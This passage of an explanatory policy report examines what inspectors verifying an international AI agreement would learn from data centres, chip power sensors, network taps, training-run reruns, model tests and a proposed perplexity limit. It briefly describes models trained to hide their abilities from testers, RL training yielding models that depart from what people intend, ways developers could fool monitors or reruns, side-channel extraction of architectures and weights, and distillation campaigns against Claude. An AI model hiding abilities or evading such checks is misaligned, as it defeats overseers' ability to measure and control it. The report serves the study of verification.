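All three experiments gave agents a complete paper, which contains far more detail than an inspector would remember from ten minutes at a screen. They also used little computing. Salunkhe and colleagues allowed at most 96 hours on one H100, an AI chip that does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. That comes to roughly 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, almost 30,000 times fewer than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run needed. An agent can learn by trial and error when each trial takes an afternoon, but not when each one occupies a large cluster for weeks.

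Coding agents weaken the protection that comes from missing code and routine engineering, and will probably weaken it further as they improve. Judgement about very large runs is harder for agents to replace, but the state most likely to send a capable inspector would probably have researchers who had already gained that judgement from working on their own models.

### Copying abilities through a model's answers

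A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weight file or recipe. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains another model on them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. They can do the same with a competitor's model through the service its customers use, although the competitor may forbid it.

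*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese companies against Anthropic's model Claude. Together, the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with it.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
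| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, tool use, data analysis, operating a computer, understanding images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, using and coordinating tools |

DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. This produced examples for training another model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, which it identified from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies.

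In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) made a broader accusation, naming the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the six have extracted billions of tokens from Claude and other American models such as GPT and Gemini, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it has greatly shortened development and reduced its cost.

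The agencies say DeepSeek used the copied answers to train its R1 and V3 models, but their list of sources includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, months after the original R1. GPT-5's answers could only have gone into later versions. Billions of tokens are also a small fraction of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro; even 100 billion would be only 0.3 percent. The copied answers could still be very valuable in the later stages of training, where developers use much less data, but they couldn't replace the main run.

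Before either account appeared, Brundage thought people sometimes overstated the effects of distillation. Even if DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on answers from OpenAI's o1, R1 did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests. Brundage expected attackers would sometimes still want the actual weights.

Distillation fails the ten-minute test because a few dozen answers give a rival almost nothing to train on. The rival needs a large collection of answers, which is a dataset and therefore an artifact, but the rival can make it without entering the developer's premises. Inspections would add to this risk mainly if inspectors could question an unreleased model.

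### One secret can leave in several ways

Because a training recipe can exist in several forms at once, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decided against matching individual protections to types of idea. They thought such a list would be incomplete and possibly misleading. The distinction between ideas and artifacts has the same problem if people use it to sort secrets into two boxes. It works better as a distinction between the routes by which a secret can leave, because what a visitor gets from the same secret depends on the route:

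| Secret | By looking | By copying | By working with its makers | By questioning the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | main settings and tricks | the full program | judgement about when to change them | clues about the architecture |
| Training data | sources and proportions | the dataset | a sense of which data is worth using | occasional memorized passages |
| Model weights | much of the architecture | the working model | advice on running it well | an imitation of some abilities |

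Calling weights an artifact and a training trick an idea is still convenient, because each name describes how most of the secret's value would leak. A training transcript contains both the recipe and saved weights, so neither name is enough on its own.

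## What inspectors learn from visiting a data centre

A data centre holds many of the secrets described so far. Its servers store weight files and datasets and run the training program. A visitor walking past them sees mostly cabinets and cables, so what inspectors can learn depends on what else is in the building and what instruments they use.

### A visit, step by step

The host would probably escort inspectors throughout the visit. Baker and colleagues point out that hosts have done this for decades in nuclear arms control. On the way in, inspectors learn where the site is and how much power and cooling equipment it has. Satellite images already give states a rough idea of a data centre's size. These details reveal none of a civilian company's ideas or artifacts, but Harack and colleagues note that armed forces may not want a rival to know where all their chips are.

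Next, the inspectors count the chips and compare them with a registry, which lists each chip's identifier and owner. Some chips can prove their identity electronically using a built-in secret digital key. This involves exchanging messages with the developer's machines, so a badly designed check could give inspectors access to files. A simpler method, which needs only a camera, is to photograph the random pattern formed by adhesive glitter and compare it on later visits.

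A rival who saw an inspector's chip count would learn how many chips the developer has and of which generation. This is commercially useful, but it doesn't include any training techniques or copies of artifacts. Someone who also knew how long a training run lasted could estimate its total computation and very roughly guess the model's size.

The inspectors then follow the cables to confirm that the declared chips have no hidden connection to other machines or to the outside world. This can become intrusive. Harack and colleagues explain that the host would have to show that nothing in the building can transmit signals except the monitored connections, which gets harder as devices get smaller. An inspector who opens a server to look for a hidden transmitter is within reach of its drives and ports, which is about as close as a visit comes to the artifacts. Even then, the weights would leave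 only if the inspector copied them or took a drive, and an escort can watch for both.

Checking seals, which show whether someone has opened a cabinet, exposes almost nothing. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a monitoring scheme, proposes occasional random checks of seals and continuous monitoring of the site's perimeter, the cabling of the verifier's own instruments, and everyone who enters or leaves. A rival could use a log of those people to decide whom to recruit or bribe, even though the log would not contain any secrets.

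Installing instruments changes the risk because they keep recording after the inspectors leave. Baker and colleagues warn that a device could have hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They suggest simple designs that both sides have examined, physical scans of the devices, and strict limits on what they can send out. The host would also take apart a random sample of the devices.

Finally, inspectors would visit more than once. Harack and colleagues consider frequent inspection of every chip infeasible, since NVIDIA alone shipped about 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023. They would use inspectors for an initial check of all the hardware, for rechecks after repairs or when the verifier demands one, and for random visits. The random samples can be small. If 1 percent of the chips in a hall are not as declared, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>)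 of including at least one of them. In a hall with 100,000 chips, inspectors would handle only 0.3 percent of the hardware on each such visit.

Repairs could bring inspectors back much more often. *RAPID-LLM* (2025), a study of how computing clusters perform, cites Meta's report of more than 400 unexpected interruptions during the 54-day training run of its Llama 3.1 405B model on about 16,000 chips. Hardware or infrastructure failures caused nearly half of them, which is almost four failures a day. If each failure led to a recheck, inspectors would be on site almost constantly and would get to know the engineers. Know-how spread between Collins's laser laboratories through repeated contact of this kind. Checking repairs in batches would avoid most of this contact.

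### The case that human senses reveal little

Inspectors at a sensitive site may notice more than they need to, even if they are not trying, and this was a serious concern in Cold War arms control negotiations. Harack and colleagues argue that AI hardware is unusually well suited to inspection. They think it "exceedingly unlikely" that someone who steps into a data centre would learn anything highly sensitive with human senses alone. Inspectors would see the building's layout, the hardware and its connections, which are what they came to check.

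The main precedent for inspecting data centres is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. Inspectors went to places far more sensitive than a data centre, under rules that the two governments agreed on after long discussions and that both could tolerate. The United States also needed special equipment to confirm that missiles leaving the factory at Votkinsk complied with the treaty, and work on such equipment began years before the signing.

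The host of a nuclear inspection can limit what inspectors see by restricting access to parts of a site, covering sensitive objects with shrouds, or letting inspectors weigh an object and measure its outside without viewing it directly. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that negotiators would still have to devise equivalents for AI hardware. They also advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from other sensitive assets, such as military equipment.

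The argument about human senses is convincing for a hall that contains only servers, because nobody can read a weight file by looking at the drive that stores it or learn the training recipe from the outside of a cabinet. The INF precedent supports less than it seems to, because that treaty banned certain missiles outright, so finding one proved a violation. AI chips would mostly remain legal, and a chip looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. An inspector who can only look learns few secrets but also cannot check any rule about what the chips are doing.

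The Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent. It lacks a formal verification protocol, and Harack and colleagues say one of the main reasons is that inspectors would have to gather information about civilian biotechnology companies, possibly including trade secrets. Counting chips is like counting missiles, but checking what developers do with the chips is more like inspecting a biotechnology laboratory.

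### Sites where researchers work too

A data centre needs a control room, where inspectors may see screens listing the jobs that are running, the number of chips each one uses and any faults. A job name can reveal an unreleased model or a technique under test. Few people normally work among the servers, and researchers can start a training run from another city. But if the company's researchers have offices in the same building, inspectors could also see their whiteboards and the loss curves on their screens.

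Conversation is harder to control than screens, and the risk of leaking a secret depends on who answers. If an inspector asks why a row of servers is idle, a technician might mention a faulty network card, while a researcher might mention a new data mixture that made the model worse.

The optimistic case therefore holds for a separate server hall, but not necessarily for a mixed site. The host can easily switch off or shroud screens, plan a route that avoids the offices, and have one briefed person answer all questions. The advice about military equipment applies here too, since a developer that keeps its researchers in another building removes most of what an inspector could overhear.

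### What the cabling suggests about training

Cabling is something inspectors are supposed to look at, and it is related to a real trade secret. A large model needs thousands of chips, and how the developer divides the work among them affects how fast and cheaply it can train. Developers often combine three methods:

- **Data parallelism** gives several groups of chips a copy of the model each and has them process different examples.
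- **Pipeline parallelism** puts successive layers of the model on different chips, which pass their results along.
- **Tensor parallelism** divides the calculations within a single layer among several chips. It requires so much communication that it usually stays inside one machine.

*RAPID-LLM* describes clusters with connections inside each server, within a rack or group of racks, and between those groups. An inspector can trace the cables to see how many chips share the fastest connections. That number limits how many chips the developer can split a layer across without slowing the computation.

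Seeing a cluster's network only narrows down how a developer might divide training across the chips. The software determines the actual division, and the same standard cluster can train many different models in different ways. An unusual network built for one kind of model would reveal more, because a specialist might work out what it is for. Even then, the inspector would learn the general approach but not the many small decisions that make it efficient.

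### What power readings show

Inspectors can detect more with instruments than with their senses alone. The crudest instrument is a meter on the building's electricity supply. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training typically keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months. When many of the chips go idle, the site's power can fall within seconds towards a floor of 20 to 25 percent, and recover just as quickly. Power use varies more randomly when the chips are answering customers. A rival with these readings could tell when a developer starts, interrupts and finishes a big training run, but not how it trains.

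*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a method for detecting the regular rhythm of training steps in a whole site's power use. The test used simulated readings because no real ones were available, so it is still unclear how well the method would work in a real data centre.

Measurements at a single chip are much more informative. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200, an AI chip, and recorded 930 five-second samples covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, answering and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on. Inspectors would need physical access to install such a sensor, and would probably have to stay on site to guard it.

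The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the optimizer updated the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp attribute the dip to memory speed, which limits the update and leaves the chip's arithmetic units less busy. An optimizer that does more arithmetic, such as Muon, might leave a different trace. If so, the dip could also give inspectors a hint about a developer's method, though the experiment did not test this.

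Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of chip, but his software learned only from recordings of permitted activities (idling and running a finished model) and flagged anything that looked different. In tests on recordings of training, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test model was small, with 168 million weights.

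However, the verifier must first record the developer's permitted work on the developer's own chips, which makes secrets harder to protect. Kimpson found that leaving out an activity made the monitor useless. Without recordings of idling, it raised an alarm during 99.97 percent of idle time. A developer would therefore have to let inspectors record every new kind of work it introduced. It could also cheat by secretly training during the recording. In one test, adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one form of disguised training. Inspectors would therefore want to know exactly what the chips were doing during the recording, which is much more intrusive than attaching a sensor.

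The recordings themselves are artifacts. Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of data, which takes up about 34 gigabytes at about 200,000 readings a second and two bytes per reading. Someone who copied it could analyse it years later with better methods.

### From the type of work to the model itself

Researchers have already used physical signals to recover details of models. *Energon* (2025) describes how an ordinary user of a machine could use a chip's power and temperature readings to infer the layers and attention heads (parallel units within a layer) of publicly available models.

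Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, recovered model architectures from the radio signals that chips give off, without access to the machine. They tested five consumer graphics cards, each running a finished model, and identified the number and types of layers with 97.6 percent accuracy and settings such as layer width with 94.0 percent. On one card, accuracy at five metres was still 86.7 percent for layers and 81.7 percent for settings, but at seven metres accuracy for layers fell to 42.3 percent. A concrete wall made little difference to accuracy.

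These results do not transfer directly to a data centre, where thousands of chips run at once and a large model is spread over many of them. Xiao and colleagues left such set-ups to future work. Their method also had difficulty with unconventional designs missing from its training examples, and a developer's most valuable architectural ideas are likely to be unconventional. Still, their receiver fitted in a backpack. The argument that human senses reveal little doesn't cover an inspector with a hidden receiver, so a host would need to check bags as well as escort inspectors.

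Recovering weights is much harder. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from a two-layer image-recognition network running on a small computer board, using a probe placed at the exposed chip. They also detected signals leaking from a consumer graphics card running a language model, up to 100 centimetres away and through glass, but they describe this part of the work as exploratory. Neither result is close to recovering a trillion weights. Horvath and colleagues point out, though, that a thief may not need all of them. If a company has adapted an openly available model by changing a small set of weights, only that set is secret.

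### What network traffic shows

Chips in a cluster constantly exchange data, and the pattern of these exchanges reveals a lot even to someone who never sees the contents. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to find faults on a commercial training platform whose customers did not want to disclose how they trained their models. The system uses a map of the cluster and records of the time, size and machines involved in each transfer.

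From one minute of these records, the system identified 19 training jobs on 2,880 chips. In five jobs with 1,024 chips each, it determined which pairs of chips were using data parallelism and which pipeline parallelism, with 100 percent accuracy. It also reconstructed the timing of the training steps with less than 0.3 percent error. Jiang and colleagues had the access of a platform operator, who controls the network switches. They could not see traffic inside a machine, so they could not detect tensor parallelism.

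An inspector with the same records would learn how the developer had actually divided the work, which could only be partly inferred from the cabling. The sizes of transfers may also reveal parts of the architecture. In a simple pipeline, the amount of data that each chip passes on is proportional to the model's width. A transfer of 4,096 tokens in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has a width of 7,168, would be about 59 million bytes at two bytes per number. Someone who saw the size of the transfer and knew or guessed the number of tokens and the bytes per number could calculate the width.

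### Comparing sensors and taps

Baker and colleagues propose two kinds of monitoring devices that sit outside the AI chips. Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Network taps copy a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or possibly individual chips. Both are meant to find work the developer has not declared, but their raw readings differ greatly in what they expose.

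| Instrument | Raw readings | What they could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Meter on the building's supply | total power over time | when runs start, pause and end |
| Sensor on one chip | a detailed electrical signal | the type of work, possibly parts of the architecture |
| Log of network traffic without contents | times, addresses and sizes | how the developer divides training, possibly the model's width |
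| Network tap | the data itself | training examples, customers' messages, programs and weights |

A tap's readings are the most dangerous because they can contain artifacts. Baker and colleagues expect the traffic between chips to include the programs the chips run. Some training systems also send the current weights over the network at every step. Keeping only a random sample of the traffic would not protect the weights for long. A tap that kept 1 percent of the traffic from each step would record about 95 percent of the weights within 300 steps, though from slightly different versions of the model. Encryption would prevent this, but the tap would then be of little use for verification unless the developer shared the key.

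The working draft mentioned earlier treats tap data as confidential for this reason. The developer keeps the data, and the verifier receives only commitments, which are short codes that don't reveal the data but stop matching it if it is changed. The verifier can later pick random samples of the data to be checked in a secured facility.

### Where measurement starts to endanger ideas

Counting chips puts neither ideas nor artifacts at much risk, because inspectors only need to see the outside of the hardware. An inspector can confirm that a hall contains 10,000 declared chips without learning what they have computed. The main risks come from the surroundings, such as an uncovered screen or a talkative researcher, and the host can deal with those before the visit.

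Inspectors learn little more from a meter for the whole building than when large runs take place. Ideas are at risk once readings are detailed enough to show individual training steps or the work of individual chips, because that detail can also reflect the architecture and how the work is divided. Artifacts are at risk once an instrument records the contents of the traffic.

States may still want the more detailed measurements. Baker and colleagues consider it useful to know whether chips are training a model or running one, but they consider this distinction too coarse for rules that forbid particular kinds of development. An agreement that only limits the number of chips can do without most of these measurements, but one that restricts what developers train probably can't.

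A device can take a detailed measurement without sending it to the verifier. Gargiulo and Kulp found that reducing their readings from 10 million a second to about 39,000 barely affected their results, so a slower sensor might be enough, although they didn't check how much of the architecture it would still reveal. Kimpson's software condenses roughly a million readings from each five-second window into 25 numbers and then into a single score. The verifier would learn far less about the model from a device that only sent an alarm when the score was too high than from the recording itself.

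## What inspectors learn from code, training records and models

An alarm that goes off whenever chips start training would be enough to check a ban on training at a particular site. Other rules might permit training but restrict how developers do it, for instance by requiring certain types of training data or algorithms, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. To check such a rule, inspectors need evidence of what the chips computed, and most of that evidence is the developer's code, data and weights.

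### What the hardware leaves open

Counting chips shows how much computing a developer could do, but not how it divided that computing among training runs. A hall of 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, would need about 29 days for 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run. In a year, the chips could finish twelve such runs or one run twelve times as large. A ceiling of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations per run would permit only the smaller runs, but the chips would be equally busy either way. Wasil and colleagues think visits to data centres could probably reveal unauthorised training only if the chips also kept logs of their activity.

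Rules on data are even harder to verify. A training program does almost the same arithmetic on virology papers as on cookbooks, so power measurements would reveal little about which it was using. To check a rule about a model's abilities, someone has to run the model, because nobody can see those abilities in the hardware or even in the weight file.

Baker and colleagues split the checking of declared work into two tasks. One is to confirm that the developer produced its models and their outputs the way it says it did. The other is to confirm that the models, data and code have the properties the rule requires. Inspectors need both, because a developer might show them a harmless model that it doesn't use, or give an honest account of a training run that broke the rules.

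### Reading code at the developer's office

Wasil and colleagues say an inspection at a developer's office could include code review. The developer would have to show inspectors the programs that prepare the data, measure the model's error and adjust its weights. Inspectors could read the code on the developer's computers, so they would not need a copy.

Suppose an agreement forbids using reinforcement learning to make models better at breaking into computers. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers also use it to improve models at mathematics and programming, so inspectors who found it in the code would not know whether the developer had broken the rule. They would have to look at the tasks, which the developer keeps as data, and at the settings that determine which tasks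 a training run uses.

By then they would have read much of the training program, including parts unrelated to the rule. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer needs 100 hours to read a program of 30,000 lines, 600 times as long as the ten minutes in the test for ideas. Inspectors could save time by searching the change history for the day when engineers added a forbidden method. But the history would also show them which changes made the developer's models better.

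Less expert inspectors would take away fewer ideas, but they also couldn't tell whether the agreement forbids an unfamiliar method.

Inspectors also need to know that the code they are shown is the code that ran. The developer could give them a commitment to its code when a run starts, and they could later check that the code they see matches it. But a developer could commit to an innocent program and run a different one. Chips that reliably report which program they are running would prevent this. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems with such chips, including how to verify a program that its authors have deliberately made hard to understand.

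### Rerunning samples of a training run

A training transcript allows a stronger check, because someone can repeat parts of the run and see whether they get the same result. Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme of this kind in 2023, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* It relies on chips that occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, in a form that inspectors can retrieve later. The developer keeps enough information about each run to prove how it arrived at those weights. A check could go roughly like this:

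1. During training, the developer keeps a transcript and saves the weights at regular intervals.
2. It gives the verifier commitments to these files, so that it can't change them unnoticed.
3. The verifier picks some segments of the run at random.
4. For each one, a machine that both sides trust loads the weights from the start of the segment, repeats the training steps with the recorded data, and compares the result with the weights saved at the end.
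5. Inspectors check that the snapshots from the chips fit the transcript, which ties it to work that the chips really did.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's run of 33 trillion tokens would divide into 1,000 segments of 33 billion tokens. Rerunning 60 of them would take about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or 17 days on 1,000 chips of the speed assumed above. If the developer had falsified 50 segments, the sample would include at least one of them about 96 percent of the time. If it had falsified only one, the chance would be 6 percent. A developer could hide the equivalent of some 250,000 books of forbidden material in that one segment. Sampling is therefore much better at confirming the size of a run than at finding a small share of forbidden data.

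Even an honest rerun may not match exactly. Computers round numbers, and chips that work in parallel may add them in a different order each time. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then another 4 gives 1,000, while adding the two fours first gives 1,010. The comparison therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat can try to stay within the tolerance. Baker and colleagues also consider it an open problem to detect code and data designed to fool a partial rerun. For example, a developer might replace forbidden documents in the transcript with harmless ones that change the weights in nearly the same way.

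The machine that reruns the training segments needs the weights, data, code and settings, so it holds both ideas and artifacts. Sampling protects the dataset fairly well, since 60 segments contain only 6 percent of it. It protects the weights much less, because any segment near the end of the run starts from an almost finished model. Baker and colleagues propose rerunning the segments on physically secured chips, probably in separate clusters that both sides trust. Inspectors would then need to see only whether the results matched.

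That works as long as they match. If a rerun fails, the developer might blame rounding, and its engineers would have to explain how their system adds up numbers across thousands of chips, which is part of the know-how that makes large training runs efficient.

A successful rerun shows that the transcript is accurate, but not that the agreement permitted the run. What else the verifier needs depends on the rule. If the rule caps computation, software could calculate the total from the transcript and release only that number. If it restricts data, a program could search the dataset for forbidden material. If it restricts methods, someone probably still has to understand the code.

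### Testing what a model can do

Inspectors can check whether a model complies with a rule on its abilities by giving it questions and tasks and scoring the results. The developer only has to let them send text to the model and receive its answers, as customers do. It keeps the weights on its own servers and doesn't have to explain the training recipe.

Inspectors could use a model's answers to test questions for distillation, but a typical test would not produce enough of them. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic described involved 1,600 times as many exchanges as a test with 10,000 questions would. Finding rare behaviours takes longer tests, though. Testers need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000. Inspectors from a rival state would also learn what an unreleased model can do, and response times might give them hints about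 its architecture.

The verifier also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that knew them in advance could train the model to give acceptable answers. If the test runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record the questions, so the verifier would need new ones for the next test.

A model may score low on a test because it lacks the ability, because the testers prompted it badly, or because the developer trained it to hide what it can do. Testers can look for hidden abilities by training the model briefly on examples of the task and then testing it again. This takes deeper access than asking questions, because a program has to load the whole weight file and change it. The developer can run that program itself without handing over the file, but then the testers have to trust that the developer did what they asked.

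Testers also need to know which model produced the answers, since a developer could secretly substitute a weaker one. They could have a trusted machine repeat some of the questions using the weights the developer committed to. Rounding is a problem here too, because a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. Baker and colleagues analyse ways to control this. They also warn that a reliable score doesn't settle the policy question. A model may verifiably score below the permitted maximum on a test that fails to measure the danger.

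### Interviews and resident evaluators

Interviews need no new technology. According to Baker and colleagues, they may reveal violations when people's accounts conflict, but it is unclear how well they would work, because some people can lie undetected. Better lie detectors might help, though governments could abuse them. Regular in-person interviews also give would-be whistleblowers a chance to speak, according to Wasil and colleagues, since an employer determined to hide something might block its staff from contacting inspectors.

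Nevo's calculation about 50 trusted employees also applies to interviews, where it helps the inspectors. If 30 people know about a forbidden project, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of revealing it in an interview, the chance that at least one does is about 79 percent. With ten people, it falls to 40 percent. A developer that wanted to cheat would therefore keep the group small, which Wasil and colleagues list as a way to evade whistleblower programmes.

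How much an interview exposes depends on the questions. To find a hidden training run, inspectors can ask engineers separately which projects they worked on in a given month, how many chips each project used and when it ended. The answers don't reveal any techniques. To check a rule on training methods, inspectors have to ask how the training works, and an honest answer reveals the developer's ideas. Interviews don't expose artifacts unless an inspector is left alone with a computer that holds them.

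The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would bring outsiders in for much longer by embedding government evaluators inside AI companies (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The evaluators would test models before a company released them and even before it used them internally, so they would routinely see models that no customer had seen.

Evaluators might have to see more than models. The draft would let CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing new models. It could also require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. To check this oversight, an evaluator would probably have to watch researchers at work and find out which experiments their AI agents had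 designed or run without them. This would reveal failed experiments, as well as successful ones long before they led to a product.

Resident evaluation is the form of inspection most likely to pass on tacit knowledge. Collins found that know-how spread between laser laboratories through repeated contact, and a resident evaluator has such contact with engineers every day. The evaluator may learn which results the engineers distrust and what they try first when a run goes wrong.

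The evaluators in the American draft would at least work for the developer's own government, but a resident inspector under a treaty might come from a rival state. The two other bills that Hashim and colleagues discuss, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave testing to independent organisations. An auditor from one of these could carry ideas between companies by auditing one developer and its competitor soon afterwards. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not apply for 18 months. But a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, so American companies will have to decide what outsiders may see well before any treaty exists.

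### Rules about the algorithm itself

In an appendix, Harack and colleagues discuss the hardest case for secrecy, a rule on algorithms, which seems to require the developer to show its algorithm to the verifier. A secret advance could also make a forbidden training run look compliant.

A secret advance matters because a limit on computation is usually a substitute for a limit on ability. Suppose states set a ceiling of 10<sup>25</sup> operations because they think anything trained with more would be too dangerous. If a developer then finds a method that gives the same performance with a quarter of the computation, it can use 10<sup>25</sup> operations to build a model that would previously have taken 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The chip count, power readings and transcript would all accurately show a run within the ceiling. Ordinary progress at the average pace from 2012 to 2023 would produce a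 fourfold gain in 16 months.

States could regularly lower the ceiling to allow for expected progress without requiring anyone to reveal a method. But the ceiling would still be too high for a developer with an unexpected breakthrough, and it would become stricter for developers who had made no progress. To set the right ceiling for each developer, the verifier would have to know how efficient that developer's methods are, and a developer with an exceptionally efficient method has the most reason to hide it.

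Banning particular training methods could reveal them, because the agreement would have to describe them, and a description may be all a rival needs to copy an idea. A list of methods too powerful to permit would be very useful to a state that had not signed. A general ban, for example on any method that greatly improves efficiency, would avoid the list, but inspectors would then have to understand every unfamiliar method they came across.

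States could instead limit how good the resulting model is. A better algorithm produces a better model, and measuring the model detects the improvement whether or not the verifier knows how the developer achieved it.

### A current example: limiting perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed a limit of this kind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggested perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", as a shared measure. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

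Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a test text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The test takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that really did come next, and averages the logarithms over all N tokens:

L = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N

L is the loss, or log-perplexity, and the perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>. Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The loss is then 0.80 and the perplexity 2.24, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.24 equally likely tokens. Lower values are better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

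OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested such limits a week earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's measurements as a first step. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

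#### What a verifier would have to run

The verifier first needs a test text that the developer has not used for training. Pachocki reported OpenAI's internal measurements, but a limit on several companies would need a common test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could easily put together a shared dataset for all the leading developers (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

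The developer then commits to the weights of its base model after pretraining, the main stage of training. A program feeds the test text through the model, looks up the probabilities and calculates the average. For a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a text of 10 million tokens, this takes about 10<sup>18</sup> operations, a ten-millionth of what the main training run took. A few dozen chips could do it within minutes. Both sides would have to trust the machine that runs the program, because otherwise the developer could invent the result or the verifier could take the weights.

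Only the loss has to leave that machine. A loss to three decimal places carries about 10 bits of information, compared with 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits for a trillion one-byte weights. If the verifier only needs to know whether the model is within the limit, one bit is enough. Very different recipes can lead to the same loss, so nobody can work backwards from it to the training method. The verifier must not be able to submit arbitrary texts and see a score for each, because it could gradually collect the model's predictions and use them for distillation.

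Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the number still gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Competitors can learn more from a series of such numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that OpenAI's pretraining had improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concluded that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 had come almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models, and that pretraining had been improving again since GPT-5.3. A rival could use that to decide where to spend its own research budget.

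Comparing losses between developers is also difficult, because each model divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead gives 0.2 for both models, and the verifier can do this without learning anything about the recipe.

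#### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published the company's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to OpenAI's proposed AI speed limit, gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on a broad scale of ability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to GPT-4o, which had roughly the same loss as o3 but scored 127.

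Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models whose weights anyone can download and estimated that ability rose about half as fast among reasoning models with the same perplexity as among the best open models overall. If the same is true of the leading closed models, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

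Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. These environments, which contain tasks and programs that score the results, are largely artifacts. A test of the base model would not involve them, but an inspector who wanted to know why a model had become more capable after pretraining would ask to see them.

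The remaining drawback is that developers can easily game the measure. They could change the training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, and Kaplan thinks this would have almost no downside for them. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model never produces the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test, yet the model could still be extremely capable.

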